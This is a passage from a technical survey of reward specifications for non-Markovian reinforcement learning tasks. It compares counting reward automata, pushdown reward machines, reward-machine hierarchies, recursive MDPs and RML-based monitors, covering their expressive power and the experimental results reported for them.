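A table cannot hold a separate estimate for every real-valued position, so Bester also tested counting machines with neural networks. The network receives the counter values as numbers and the machine's state as a set of inputs, one per state. This may be an advantage over an ordinary reward machine, whose states the network receives as unrelated alternatives even when they represent neighbouring counts.

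The test environment, PuckWorld, contains a puck that the agent pushes around, three moving targets and an enemy. The agent must stay close to each target for N time steps in a fixed order, and it fails if it comes too close to the enemy or to the wrong target. The agent observes positions and velocities as twelve real numbers. The machine has three states and three counters.

These counters hold the time still to spend near each target, so they must start at N, although the definition starts counters at 0. Something outside the machine therefore has to set them. The machine then counts down from three given numbers and never has to compare one count with another. For a fixed N, a chain of 3N states would do the same.

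Bester compared three learning methods over 10 runs, with a reward of 1 at the end and nothing before it. The agent with counting machines learned much faster than the reward-machine agent, and both clearly outperformed a standard deep Q-network, which uses no counterfactual experiences. However, the counting agent updated its network four times as often for each environment step. Bester attributes the counting agent's faster learning to these extra updates, which a reward-machine agent could make too.

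Two additions from the thesis had mixed results. Reward shaping derived from the counting machine's structure improved learning in LetterEnv, in the office and in PuckWorld. The older automatic shaping for reward machines often failed to find a solution with the large machines these tasks require. Splitting the task into subtasks and learning them in parallel worked best in the office but converged to suboptimal policies in LetterEnv.

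### How two counters can simulate a Turing machine

Bester and colleagues claim that their machines can model a reward function expressible in any formal language. The claim rests on Marvin Minsky's 1960s theorem that a machine with two counters can simulate any Turing machine. The thesis credits the result to a 1966 paper by Patrick Fischer.

The proof first encodes a Turing machine's tape as two numbers. Splitting the tape at the reading head gives two stacks, one for each side. Moving the head takes a symbol from one stack and puts a symbol on the other. If the symbols are the digits 1 and 2, each stack can be read as a number in base 3. Pushing a digit d onto a stack changes its number from x to 3x + d, and dividing by 3 recovers the digit as the remainder.

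A counter machine can multiply by using a spare counter, though not in one move. To triple x, it repeatedly subtracts 1 from x and adds 3 to the spare counter until x is 0. Three counters can represent two stacks, with one counter for each stack and a spare that they share.

The second part of the proof packs these three values, i, j and h, into a single counter as

2ⁱ · 3ʲ · 5ʰ.

For example, the values 2, 1 and 0 become 12. The machine increases i by 1 by doubling 12 to 24, and reduces j by 1 by dividing 12 by 3 to get 4. If the number is not divisible by 3, j is zero. The machine uses the other counter as workspace for these operations, so two counters are enough.

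Even a single doubling takes many moves. To double 12, the machine has to subtract 1 twelve times between one event and the next. This requires silent moves, which are transitions that read no event, and the definition of a counting reward automaton allows them.

### One move per environment step

The learning algorithms, however, never use silent moves. They apply the transition function once after each environment step, to the events on that step. Counting machines that work this way can do more than match counts but are far weaker than Turing machines.

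A counting reward automaton can reward visits 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. A finite reward machine can do this only if the number of visits is limited. The counting automaton needs two states, p and q, and two counters, x and y. In state p, a visit with x above 0 subtracts 1 from x, adds 1 to y and gives no reward. A visit with x at 0 gives a reward of 1, adds 2 to y and switches to q, where the counters swap roles.

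Visit 1 yields the reward and sets y to 2. Visits 2 and 3 move the 2 to x, and visit 4 yields the reward and raises x to 4. Visits 5 to 8 move the 4 back to y, and visit 9 yields the next reward. Each gap between rewards is two visits longer than the one before.

Such a machine cannot remember a long sequence. If each step changes a counter by at most m, each counter has at most nm + 1 possible values after n steps, so a machine with |U| states and k counters has at most |U| · (nm + 1)ᵏ configurations. Suppose the agent makes n left or right turns and must then repeat them. Each of the 2ⁿ possible sequences is in its own history class and needs its own configuration, but 2ⁿ exceeds the bound when n is large.

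For 20 turns there are 1,048,576 sequences. Two counters that change by at most 1 per turn have 441 combinations of values, so the machine needs at least 2,378 states to distinguish the sequences. For 40 turns it needs more than 650 million. Since 2ⁿ eventually outgrows any power of n, no fixed number of states and counters is enough for every number of turns n. Retracing a route through a maze requires the same kind of memory, so without silent moves counting machines cannot express even all Type 2 tasks.

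Allowing silent moves removes this limit but invalidates the bound Γ, which assumes one increment per environment step. Suppose a machine sets its counter to 1 at the first event and doubles it at each of the next 19. Its largest increment is 2, so the bound for 20 steps is 40, but the counter reaches 524,288. The product MDP would have to be far larger than the formula indicates. The paper's claim of Turing power therefore applies to a different machine from the one its algorithms train.

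### Why the computation has to halt

Silent moves also let the machine run forever between two events. A Turing machine that recognises a language may do this, but an agent must receive a reward after every step, even if it is 0.

An agent's events might spell out the text of a computer program, with a reward of 1 due on any step at which the text so far is a program that eventually halts. A machine with two counters can simulate the program and output 1 if it halts. If the program never halts, neither does the simulation, so the agent never receives the 0 it is due. The machine cannot solve this by stopping after some computable number of moves, because for any such limit, some programs halt later. It could spread the simulation over later environment steps and output the reward when it finishes, but that would implement a different reward function.

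The set of halting programs is recursively enumerable, meaning that some Turing machine confirms every member but may run forever on anything else. A language is decidable if some Turing machine always halts with the right answer. Every decidable language is recursively enumerable, but not the other way round. Bester and colleagues claim that counting reward automata cover all recursively enumerable languages, and even "any formal language". But some formal languages, such as the set of programs that never halt, are not recursively enumerable.

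In his thesis, Bester claims only that counting reward automata can express the decidable languages. This is correct when a reward is due at every step, as long as the machine may use silent moves and always finishes them. He still calls this class "type-0", although in the Chomsky hierarchy that term means the recursively enumerable languages.

The thesis also describes the machines as compatible with any reward function that a well-defined algorithm can compute. This is too strong for another reason, which is that the machine must output the right number as well as recognise the history. In the simpler version, the output depends on the state, the events and the zero test, which have finitely many combinations, so the machine can give only finitely many different rewards. It can count visits without limit, but it cannot give a reward of n for the nth visit. The general version doesn't help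 if every visit is the same environment step, because its finitely many reward functions do not take the counters as inputs. Silent moves that each gave a reward of 1 could add up to n, but in the product MDP the agent receives only the reward from the move that reads the events.

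## Adding a stack: pushdown reward machines

Unlike counters that change once per environment step, a stack can store a route of arbitrary length, because each new item goes on top and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Varricchione and colleagues add one stack to a reward machine and call the result a pushdown reward machine.

### States, a stack and its top symbol

A pushdown reward machine has a finite set of states and a stack of symbols from a finite stack alphabet. The stack starts with a single symbol, Z. The machine's configuration is its state together with the whole string of symbols on the stack. At each step, the machine uses three pieces of information:

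- its state u;
- the set of events σ from the labelling function;
- the symbol z on top of the stack.

The current state, the event and the top stack symbol z together determine the next state, the reward, and a string of symbols that replaces z. If the string is empty, the machine pops z, which means removing it from the stack. If the string is z with another symbol in front, the machine pushes that symbol on top of z. It can push several symbols in one move but pop only one, and it cannot read below the top symbol without popping it. The definition also allows silent moves, which read no event. To keep the machine deterministic, if a state and top symbol allow a silent move, they cannot also allow a move that reads an event.

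The maze task, in which the agent finds a treasure and returns along the same path, needs four states: "searching", "returning", success and failure. In "searching", the machine pushes every move. When the agent finds the treasure, the machine switches to "returning". Each move must then be the opposite of the direction on top of the stack, and the machine pops that direction. A wrong move leads to failure with a reward of −1, and a correct move onto the exit earns 1. On the route from the earlier example, where the treasure is one step up and one step right, the machine runs as follows:

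| Step | Events | State | Stack afterwards, top first | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | searching → searching | up, Z | 0 |
| 2 | right, treasure | searching → returning | right, up, Z | 0 |
| 3 | left | returning → returning | up, Z | 0 |
| 4 | down, exit | returning → success | Z | 1 |

If the agent went down at step 3, the machine would move to failure, because the opposite of "right" is "left".

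The labelling function can still make this specification fail. In Varricchione and colleagues' definition, it returns the action the agent chose, whether or not the agent moved. If the agent tries to move up into a wall, it stays where it is, but the machine pushes "up" and later requires "down". Moving down then takes the agent off its original path, unless there is also a wall below. A labelling function that returns only changes of position avoids this.

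### Between one counter and two

A stack can simulate one counter by storing one identical symbol per unit above a bottom marker. The machine pushes m symbols to add m, pops m symbols to subtract m, and tests for zero by checking whether the marker is on top. Varricchione and colleagues give a general translation of this kind, using silent moves for the pops. Their translation mistakenly assigns the reward for a subtraction to the last silent move, but their product MDP includes only the reward from the move that reads the events. Assigning the reward to that move instead corrects the error.

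One stack is strictly more powerful than one counter, a result from Patrick Fischer's 1966 paper. But a single stack is weaker than two counters with silent moves, which can simulate any Turing machine.

The ranking changes if machines make only one move per environment step, as they do in the learning algorithm for counters. Some tasks then need counters and others need a stack. Two counters can still check AᴺBᴺCᴺ, which one stack cannot. But no fixed number of counters can check that an agent has retraced its route, which the stack machine for the maze does without any silent moves.

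Pushdown reward machines cover exactly the deterministic context-free languages, those that an automaton with a stack can recognise without guessing. Some context-free languages are not deterministic, such as the language of even-length palindromes, sequences that read the same forwards and backwards. In the maze, the treasure marks the point where the machine stops pushing and starts popping. If the agent should instead earn a reward whenever its moves so far form an even-length palindrome, nothing marks the middle. A nondeterministic automaton can guess where the middle is, but a reward machine cannot rely on guesses, and following all of them at once would take a separate stack for each.

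The deterministic languages still include much of what programmers write grammars for. Varricchione and colleagues point to LR grammars, which compilers use to read programs from left to right, and suggest translating them into pushdown reward machines automatically. Silent moves are also easier to handle than with two counters, because a standard construction finds and removes endless runs of them in a deterministic stack automaton. The machine can then always produce a reward.

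### The marked palindrome

The size comparison between stacks and counters relies on a much older proof. *Counter Machines and Counter Languages* (Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg, 1968) considers words made of a string of 0s and 1s, a marker, and the same string backwards, such as 011x110. The maze has the same structure, with four directions instead of two digits and the treasure as the marker.

Suppose a machine with q states and k counters recognises these words. After any two different strings of length n, it must be in different configurations, because otherwise it would accept the same second half after both. There are 2ⁿ such strings. If no counter exceeds t, the machine has at most q · (t + 1)ᵏ configurations, so

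q · (t + 1)ᵏ ≥ 2ⁿ.

Without silent moves, t can grow only in proportion to n, so the inequality fails for large n, as in the earlier example of an agent repeating its turns. With silent moves, the counters can grow faster, but the inequality requires t to be at least on the order of 2 to the power n/k. Adding counters reduces the exponent, but for any fixed number of counters t must still grow exponentially with n. Since each move changes a counter by a limited amount, the machine needs exponentially many moves to reach such values.

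The maze allows 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of 20 moves. In a machine with four states and two counters, a counter must therefore reach at least 524,287 on some of them. For 40 moves, that minimum is about 550 billion.

Fischer and colleagues also show that this limitation comes from reading the input only once. A counter machine that can move back and forth over a word of length n can check it in time proportional to n²/log n. It takes about log n symbols at a time, stores them as a number, and compares them with the matching symbols in the other half. A reward machine can't do this, because it reads each event as it happens and has no copy to reread.

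A stack stores a route of n moves by pushing one symbol per move. But there are as many possible stack contents as there are routes, so an agent that sees the whole stack still has to learn an enormous number of cases.

### How large the policy becomes

The product MDP has states (s, u, ζ), where ζ is the stack content. Varricchione and colleagues compare full-stack policies, which can use all of ζ, with top-k policies, which can use only its top k symbols.

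Let the stack alphabet have g symbols and let episodes last n steps. If a move pushes at most m symbols, and at most e silent moves push symbols between two events, the stack never grows beyond

h = n · m · (e + 1)

symbols. It therefore has at most 1 + g + g² + … + gʰ possible contents. For a top-k policy, the sum stops at gᵏ however long the episode is. Their four theorems state by what factor the machine's memory can multiply the size of the policy:

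| Theorem | Policy and task | Factor, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full stack, any task | At most gʰ, or h if g = 1 |
| 2 | Top k symbols, any task | At most gᵏ, or k if g = 1 |
| 3 | All counter values, any deterministic context-free task | At most gʰ for a suitable counter machine |
| 4 | All counter values, marked palindromes | At least 2ⁿ for every counter machine |

Theorem 3 holds because a counter machine can represent each stack content by one combination of counter values. Theorem 4 applies the argument of Fischer and colleagues to an episode in which the marker might not appear until the end, so the machine has to store all n symbols.

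The maze machine has four symbols, one for each direction. It pushes one symbol per step and makes no silent moves, so after at most 20 steps its stack has about 1.47 trillion possible contents. A top-1 policy distinguishes only five cases, which are the four directions that can be on top and the empty stack. In a maze of 20 by 20 cells, with two working states, the policy has at most 4,000 situations to learn about.

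This large difference comes from hiding most of the memory, which a designer could also do with counters. For AᴺBCᴺ, the top symbol only shows whether any units are left, which an agent could also learn from just the result of the zero test. The full-stack policy for marked palindromes grows exponentially, like the counter policy. In the maze, the stack helps because it always keeps the latest move on top. A counter machine stores that move as part of a large number and would have to calculate it before showing it to the agent.

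### When hiding the rest of the stack loses reward

In the maze, the top symbol is all the agent needs from the stack to choose its best move. During the search, the best move follows the shortest route to the treasure, and on the way back the top symbol determines the only correct move.

Other tasks require looking ahead. In Varricchione and colleagues' example, the stack holds a list of rooms to clean, each of which needs different supplies from a storage room. An agent that sees the whole list can collect everything in one visit, but one that sees only the next room may have to return repeatedly.

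They propose a test for whether a policy needs to see only the top k stack symbols, using value iteration, which computes the optimal value of every state from known transition probabilities. Two states of the product MDP are k-equivalent if they have the same environment state, machine state and top k symbols. If k-equivalent states always have the same value and the same set of optimal actions, the best top-k policy does as well as the best full-stack policy. The product is infinite, so in practice they use the episode length to limit the stack height.

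This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, and the paper's maze task fails it when rewards are discounted. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent is three moves from the treasure. If it has made five moves so far, it needs 11 more to get there and back, and the reward is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If it has reached the same cell by a detour of seven moves, it needs 13 more, and the reward is worth about 0.28. The last move can be the same in both cases, so the two states are 1-equivalent but have different values. Hiding the rest of the stack still doesn't reduce the agent's return, because the best next move is the same. It is enough for every group of k-equivalent states to share at least one optimal action, which the top-k policy can then choose.

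The test also takes a lot of computation. It requires solving the full-stack problem first, which a top-k policy is supposed to avoid, so for larger tasks a designer has to reason about the task directly. Even if a good top-k policy exists, Q-learning may not find it, since the reward may not be Markovian in what the agent sees. Varricchione and colleagues note that only the full-stack agent is certain to reach an optimal policy in the limit.

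They measured the loss in PaintWorld, an environment where each episode starts with one to five paint stains and the stack holds one identical symbol for each stain. The agent can request i units of soap, with i from 1 to 5, at a penalty of i/(i + 1). One large request carries a smaller total penalty than several small ones, so the best choice is to request exactly as many units as there are stains. They trained five agents, which saw the top one, two, three, four or five symbols. The agents did better the more symbols they saw, and only the one that saw all five behaved optimally.

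An agent that requests exactly as much soap as it needs incurs an average penalty of 0.71 over the five possible numbers of stains. An agent that sees only the top symbol knows that there is some paint but not how much. If surplus soap does no harm, its best fixed choice is to request five units every time, for a penalty of 0.83.

### Letters and treasure mazes

Varricchione and colleagues trained four agents in LetterEnv, the grid that Bester and colleagues built for AᴺBCᴺ, where each visit to A had a 1/2 probability of turning the cell into B. One agent saw the top of the stack, one saw the full stack, and two had a counter, one with ordinary Q-learning and one with counterfactual Q-learning. The top-of-stack agent and the counterfactual agent learned the task, though the counterfactual agent's results varied more between test episodes. The full-stack agent and the counter agent with ordinary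 Q-learning began to improve only towards the end of training. These two performed about equally, as expected, because seeing a whole stack of one kind of symbol gives an agent the same information as a counter.

The stack agents in this comparison had no counterfactual experiences. The version of the paper at KR 2025, a knowledge representation conference, adds a method that generates them. It combines the machine's states with only the stack contents that have occurred during training, so the agent doesn't have to update its estimates for every possible stack.

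The same four kinds of agent then had to find a treasure and retrace their steps in mazes of three sizes:

| Agent | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the stack | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Full stack | Learned | Failed | Failed |
| Counters, Q-learning | Learned | Failed | Failed |
| Counters, counterfactual Q-learning | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The counter agents were at a disadvantage in these mazes because their machine stored the route as a number in base 4, adding 4ⁱ times the value of the direction (0 to 3) at step i. A counting automaton can add only constants, so it had to build up each amount by repeatedly adding 4. At step 19, a move to the right adds about 825 billion, which takes about 206 billion additions. Episodes ended at either a maximum number of steps or a limit on running time, and Varricchione and colleagues think the time limit probably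 cut many of the counter agents' episodes short. Counterfactual Q-learning took even more computation because it also had to update the estimates for an exponential number of counter combinations.

Fischer and colleagues' argument implies that no cleverer encoding would have kept the counters small. But ordinary computer arithmetic can add a large number in one operation, so much of the delay came from following the counting automaton's rules literally. The experiment is therefore better evidence about computing time than about how much experience each agent needs. The full-stack agent failed in the two larger mazes even without this delay, which suggests that the small policy mattered most for the top-1 agent.

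A harder version has several treasures. The agent finds a safe location, then fetches the treasures one at a time, retracing its path to the safe location after each. It then retraces its original path to the exit. The route from the exit stays at the bottom of the stack while the machine pushes and pops the treasure routes above it. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells, the top-1 agent learned the task but the full-stack agent did not. Varricchione and colleagues left out the counter agents because of the exponential growth.

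### Longer deliveries and moving balls

DeliverWorld tests whether an agent can handle longer tasks than those it trained on. At the start of each episode, an event gives a sequence of location types, such as a shopping mall or a clothing store, and the agent must deliver a package to one location of each type in order. The episode takes place on a 20 by 20 grid, which can contain several locations of the same type. Some agents used ordinary Q-learning, and others used a hierarchical method in which a high-level policy chooses subtasks and low-level policies, which see only the top symbol on the stack, carry them out.

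With eight deliveries in both training and testing, the hierarchical top-2 agent learned fastest. Varricchione and colleagues suggest that it could choose a mall, for example, based on the stop that comes after it. The top-1 agents also learned the task with either method. The full-stack agent with ordinary Q-learning made no progress.

They then trained top-1 and top-2 agents on four deliveries and tested them on eight. The hierarchical agents eventually completed the longer task consistently, while the ordinary Q-learning agents improved but did not. A top-k agent can transfer what it has learned because it sees the same one or two symbols at the top of the stack whether four packages are left or eight. An agent with a separate table for every full stack or counter value would have no estimates for the longer episodes.

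In WaterWorld, the agent moves among balls in a continuous space. It must touch eight balls numbered 2 to 9, in any order, and for each one the machine pushes "even" or "odd" onto its stack. The agent must then touch ball 0 when the top symbol is "even" and ball 1 when it is "odd", until the stack is empty. Varricchione and colleagues trained three agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for training neural-network policies. One saw the machine's state and the top of its stack, one had no memory, and one used a recurrent network that could learn to remember earlier observations.

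On a 17 by 17 map, the agent with the stack completed the task almost immediately. The recurrent agent improved considerably, but its results still varied widely at the end. On a 20 by 20 map, only the agent with the stack succeeded, consistently from the 20th training episode. The comparison shows the benefit of giving an agent the right memory instead of making it learn what to remember, but not that the memory has to be a stack. Because there are only eight symbols to store, a finite reward machine with a few hundred states could give the same rewards. DeliverWorld is finite too.

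### Hierarchies without recursion

A stack can also record which reward machine called which, and where each caller should resume. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) uses a call stack to let one reward machine call another and resume when the called machine reaches an accepting state. To make a book, for example, the main machine calls a machine for paper and a machine for leather, in either order, and then waits for a final event.

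In a hierarchy of reward machines, no machine can call itself, directly or through other machines. Each machine is therefore on the call stack at most once, so the stack has finitely many possible contents. An ordinary reward machine can use one state for each combination of call stack and current state, so hierarchies express only regular tasks. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that this flat machine always exists, but that its size can be exponential in the number of levels.

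If the lowest machine waits for one event and each machine above it calls the next one down twice, the machine at level 20 waits for 2¹⁹, or 524,288, events. This hierarchy has 20 machines with at most three states each, while an equivalent flat machine needs 524,289 states.

The compact form helps most when a program has to infer the machines. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues infer them with ILASP, starting with simple tasks and letting later machines call those already learned. In a grid world of crafting tasks, learning all the machines took 17 to 27 minutes on average, depending on the type of grid, whereas learning an equivalent flat machine was often infeasible. The policies for the simple tasks also help the agent explore. In one setting with four rooms and lava, an agent without them needed 128 times as many episodes to collect enough successful examples of a task that involved filling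 a bucket with milk.

The maze would require a machine that calls itself. The grammar rule P → u P d means reading an upward move, calling P, and then waiting for a downward move. Each step of the outward route adds one unfinished call to the stack, so the stack has no maximum height.

### Recursion in the environment

*Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) allows such calls but puts them in the model of the environment. A recursive MDP consists of several smaller MDPs that can call one another or themselves. Each has entry points and exits, which act like the arguments and return values of a function. Since calls can nest without limit, recursive MDPs are as expressive as MDPs with an unbounded stack.

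They propose a context-free reward machine as one application. In their example, an agent must reach a target without draining its battery. Each time step at a charging station adds one unit of charge, and each action uses one. They represent charging as a call and discharging as a return, so the height of the call stack equals the battery level. The stack must be unbounded only if the battery has no maximum capacity. A battery with a capacity of c units has c + 1 possible levels, which a finite machine can track. Varricchione and colleagues observe that the paper mentions context-free reward machines without formally proving that recursive MDPs can express them, and they leave the exact connection to pushdown reward machines open.

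The agent also gets different information about the stack. A top-k policy uses only the top k stack symbols, whereas Hahn and colleagues replace the stack with the expected future reward from each exit of the current component. Suppose that exits A and B lead to further rewards of 10 and 4 under one stack, and of 20 and 14 under another. Exit A is worth 6 more in both cases, so the agent should behave the same way. Their algorithm, Recursive Q-learning, subtracts the smallest exit value from every exit value, which turns both stacks into (6, 0). A component with only one exit always gives (0), so the agent needs no information about the stack there.

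Unlike hiding part of the stack, this loses no reward if the exit values are correct. But the agent has to learn these values while using them, and because they are real numbers, a table has to round them. Hahn and colleagues prove that Recursive Q-learning converges if every component has a single exit, or if the environment is deterministic and every policy terminates. They give no such guarantee for the general case with several exits, where it is undecidable whether some policy earns more than a given amount.

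One context-free test task used a 3 by 3 grid. The agent had to finish in the centre after a sequence of moves that formed a palindrome of even length. Moves into a wall counted as part of the sequence, which made the task possible. For example, from the middle of the top row, the agent could go up, down, down and up. The first move hits the wall, and the other three take the agent to the centre, to the bottom row and back to the centre.

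Since nothing marks the middle of the palindrome, Hahn and colleagues used a nondeterministic automaton and gave the agent a special action to signal the start of the second half. The agent used the same action to signal that it had finished. The reward was 50 for success, −5 for a move that made the automaton reject, and −1 for every other step. Over ten runs, a neural-network version of Recursive Q-learning converged to an optimal policy, while a standard deep Q-network that treated calls and returns as ordinary steps did not find a good policy.

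Letting the agent resolve the automaton's guesses works here because the agent gains from guessing correctly. It would fail if the automaton penalised the sequences it recognised, because the agent could avoid the penalty by announcing the middle in the wrong place.

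## Storing values in variables: reward machines built on the Runtime Monitoring Language

Counting reward automata and pushdown reward machines read events from a fixed list, so neither can store an arbitrary number from an event, such as a trip length of 3.7 kilometres. Donnelly and colleagues store such values in variables. They turn monitors written in the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), an existing language for checking running software, into reward machines.

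### Monitors and their verdicts

Runtime verification checks a program while it runs. A monitor reads the program's events one at a time and compares them with a specification of the permitted sequences. *Can determinism and compositionality coexist in RML?* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2020) places the method between formal verification and testing. It starts from a precise specification, as formal verification does, but covers only the runs that take place, as testing does. This suits reinforcement learning, where a reward machine also has to evaluate a single history as it unfolds.

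After each event, an RML monitor returns one of four verdicts, which the language's own guide, RML's *Runtime Monitoring Language*, defines as follows:

| Verdict | Events so far | Possible continuations |
|---|---|---|
| True | Correct | All are correct |
| Maybe True | Correct | Some are incorrect |
| Maybe False | Not correct | Some are correct |
| False | Not correct | None is correct |

In the coffee task, the verdict is Maybe False until the agent delivers the coffee, and it becomes False if the agent breaks a decoration first. After the delivery, the verdict is True if the specification allows anything to follow and Maybe True if it doesn't. Some papers call Maybe True "currently true" and Maybe False "currently false".

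### Events, variables and terms

An RML event is a list of named properties, such as an action, a direction and a distance. An event type is a pattern for such events. It matches any event that has the listed properties, whatever else the event contains, and it can have variables in place of values:

```
out(d)  matches {action:'move', direction:'out',  distance:d};
back(d) matches {action:'move', direction:'back', distance:d};
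```

When out(d) matches an event with distance 3.7, the monitor binds d to 3.7. A later back(d) matches only a return of 3.7. An event type can also include inequalities, so a designer can define a type that matches any return of at least d.

A specification combines event types into terms, each of which describes a set of event sequences:

- Two terms in a row mean that the first sequence comes before the second.
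- `t1 ∨ t2` is a choice between two terms.
- `t1 ∧ t2` requires the events to satisfy both terms at once.
- `t1 | t2` is a shuffle, in which the two sequences can interleave in any way. (In regular expressions, the same symbol means a choice.)
- `{let x; t}` declares a variable x that exists only inside t.
- `if (condition) t1 else t2` selects a term by testing stored values.

RML also has the operators `*` for repetition and `?` for an optional part. The word `empty` stands for the sequence with no events, and `all` stands for every sequence.

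The position of `let` determines how long a variable keeps its value. RML's guide illustrates this with a program that opens and closes files. In `{let f; open(f) close(f)}*`, each repetition has its own `f`, so the program can open and close different files one after another. In `{let f; (open(f) close(f))*}`, the first file sets `f` for all repetitions, so opening a different file violates the specification.

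Finally, a definition can have numerical parameters and refer to itself with new values, so RML can calculate as well as compare. In the guide's example, the definition `Size<s>` tracks the length of a queue. It continues as `Size<s+1>` after an item joins and as `Size<s-1>` after one leaves.

### AABB, one event at a time

Donnelly and colleagues specify N occurrences of A followed by N of B as follows, where `a` and `b` are the event types for the two events:

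```
Main = A<1>;
A<n> = a (A<n+1> ∨ B<n-1>);
B<n> = if (n>0) b B<n-1> else b;
```

The monitor works by rewriting. It removes the event it has just read from the front of the term, and what is left describes the events that may still follow. On AABB, it proceeds like this:

| Event | Remaining term | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `A<1>` | |
| A | `A<2> ∨ B<0>` | Maybe False |
| A | `A<3> ∨ B<1>` | Maybe False |
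| B | `B<0>` | Maybe False |
| B | `empty` | Maybe True |

After the first A, the agent can produce another A or switch to B. After the second A, `B<1>` requires two B's, because the definition matches one B when n is 1 and a last one when n is 0. The first B rules out `A<3>`, which can only start with an A. After the second B, nothing is left to match, so the sequence is complete. A third B would produce the verdict False, since `empty` cannot match any event.

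The remaining term is the monitor's configuration. After i occurrences of A, it is `A<i+1> ∨ B<i-1>`. This term must be different for every i because each count is in its own history class. The specification has the same three lines for all N, but the monitor can reach infinitely many terms.

### Going back as far as you came

In Donnelly and colleagues' example of a numerical task, an event type matches a move of any distance and the specification stores the distance for later. With the two event types above, "go back as far as you came" takes one line:

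```
Main = {let d; out(d) back(d)};
```

An outward trip of 3.7 kilometres leaves the term `back(3.7)`. A return trip of 3.7 kilometres then gives the verdict Maybe True, and a return trip of 4 kilometres gives False.

A register automaton could also compare the two distances for equality, but RML allows inequalities, so a designer can accept a return that is at least as long as the outward trip, or one that differs from it by at most a metre. RML can also add a reported distance to a parameter. If the outward journey has several stages, the specification can add up their lengths and subtract each stage of the return. Register automata lack this arithmetic, and a counting reward automaton can add only constants from a finite list.

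RML is not limited to a fixed number of stored values either. Ancona, Franceschini and colleagues (2019), in *A deterministic event calculus for effective runtime verification*, specify a collection from which a program can take items in any order. The same specification works for a courier who may deliver pending orders in any order:

```
Orders = {let a; order(a) (deliver(a) | Orders)}?;
```

After orders from addresses 417 and 82, the term is `deliver(417) | (deliver(82) | Orders)`. Each order adds a part with its own copy of the variable `a`, so any number of orders can be pending. The verdict is Maybe True only when no orders are pending.

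The same technique handles "never visit the same address twice", which no automaton with a fixed number of registers can check:

```
other(a) not matches visit(a);
New = {let a; visit(a) (New ∧ other(a)*)}?;
```

After a visit to 417, the remaining term is `New ∧ other(417)*`. From then on, every event must satisfy both parts, and the second part rejects another visit to 417. Each new address adds a condition, so the term grows with the number of visits and the monitor stores every address.

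### Why the leftmost option wins

An event sometimes fits more than one part of a term. A nondeterministic monitor would have to follow every possibility, and their number can grow exponentially. RML avoids this by always using the leftmost part that can accept the event and never going back to try another. Ancona, Franceschini and colleagues report benchmarks in *RML* in which combining this rule with simplifying terms during the run made monitors significantly faster. The rule also guarantees that each history leaves only one remaining term, which a reward machine needs to give a definite reward at each step.

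The disadvantage is that familiar operators no longer have their usual meaning. Ancona and colleagues give the example `a?(ab)?`, an optional a followed by an optional ab. As a regular expression, it matches the sequence ab by skipping the first part. An RML monitor matches the a with the first part, is left with `(ab)?`, and rejects the b.

Some specifications depend on this rule. To require that a courier serve customers in the order in which they placed their orders, a designer can adapt the specification that Ancona and colleagues give for a first-in, first-out queue:

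```
Queue = {let a; order(a)
          ((deliver | Queue) ∧ (deliver >> (deliver(a) all)))}?;
```

Here `deliver` without an address matches any delivery. The operator `>>` applies the condition on its right only to events of the type on its left, so the last part requires the next delivery to go to `a`. With the leftmost rule, each delivery counts towards the oldest pending order. Without this rule, the monitor could accept orders from 1, 1 and 2 followed by deliveries to 1, 2 and 1, which are out of sequence. This task is not context-free, so a single stack is not enough, but Ancona and colleagues state that RML monitors check such properties in time proportional to the length of the event sequence.

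RML can express everything an ordinary reward machine can, but the leftmost rule makes Donnelly and colleagues' argument for this incomplete. They point out that RML has all the operators of regular expressions, but copying a regular expression into RML can change which sequences it accepts, as happens with `a?(ab)?`. A designer can instead translate the reward machine's automaton, with one definition per state and one option per event. Each event then fits at most one option, so the order of the options makes no difference.

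RML can simulate counting reward automata in the same way, with one definition per state and one parameter per counter, as long as the automaton makes one move per event. Earlier work proved that trace expressions, the formalism from which RML developed, are more expressive than linear temporal logic. Donnelly and colleagues leave open exactly which class of languages RML monitors can recognise.

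### RMLGym: the verdict as the only feedback

The first system to use RML for rewards, *RMLGym* (Unniyankal, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023), came two years earlier. It connects RML monitors to OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of reinforcement learning environments. After each step, RMLGym sends selected observations to the monitor as an event and receives a verdict. A configuration file assigns a reward to each verdict, for example 1 for True, −1 for False and 0 for the other two. The learning algorithm needs no changes because it receives observations and rewards in the usual form.

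They tested the system on a pendulum that the agent has to swing upright and keep there. The specification repeatedly checked whether the angle was within 0.5 radians of vertical, giving a reward of 1 when it was and −1 when it was not. With PPO, the agent reached an average return of about 130 in under 250,000 steps, while an agent with the environment's standard reward took about 300,000 steps to reach that level. Two other algorithms, TD3 and SAC, reached 150 in fewer than 20,000 steps.

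These returns do not fit RML's definition of the verdicts. Once the angle has been out of range, no continuation can make the sequence correct, so the verdict should stay False for the rest of the episode. An episode lasts 200 steps, and a return of 150 corresponds to 175 steps in range and 25 outside it. Since the pendulum first has to swing up, most of the steps in range must have come after steps outside it. The monitor therefore seems to have evaluated each angle separately.

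If so, the reward was Markovian and the experiment required no memory. Unniyankal and colleagues left non-Markovian problems to future work, along with rewards that reflect how well the agent satisfies a specification. Adalat and Belardinelli later used temporal logic to build monitors that produce such rewards.

### Making the term part of the agent's state

In a non-Markovian task, the verdict alone does not give the agent enough information, so Donnelly and colleagues also let the agent see the monitor's remaining term. The result is again the product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, t) of environment state and term. Tabular Q-learning loses its guarantee of convergence if there are infinitely many terms, so their experiments use tasks that produce only finitely many.

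For function approximation, they suggest giving the agent a vector instead. The vector can mark which variables currently hold a value, but this may discard information that the task requires. If the values are numbers, the vector can contain the numbers themselves.

The term also allows an intermediate reward. A verdict often stays at Maybe False from the first event to the last, so it does not show the agent that it has completed a stage. Donnelly and colleagues add a reward whenever an event changes the term. In their main experiment, the rewards were:

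| Occasion | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maybe True (task completed) | 100 |
| Maybe False | 0 |
| False (task failed) | −40 |
| The term changes | 10 |
| First time the agent reaches a pair (s, t) | 2 |

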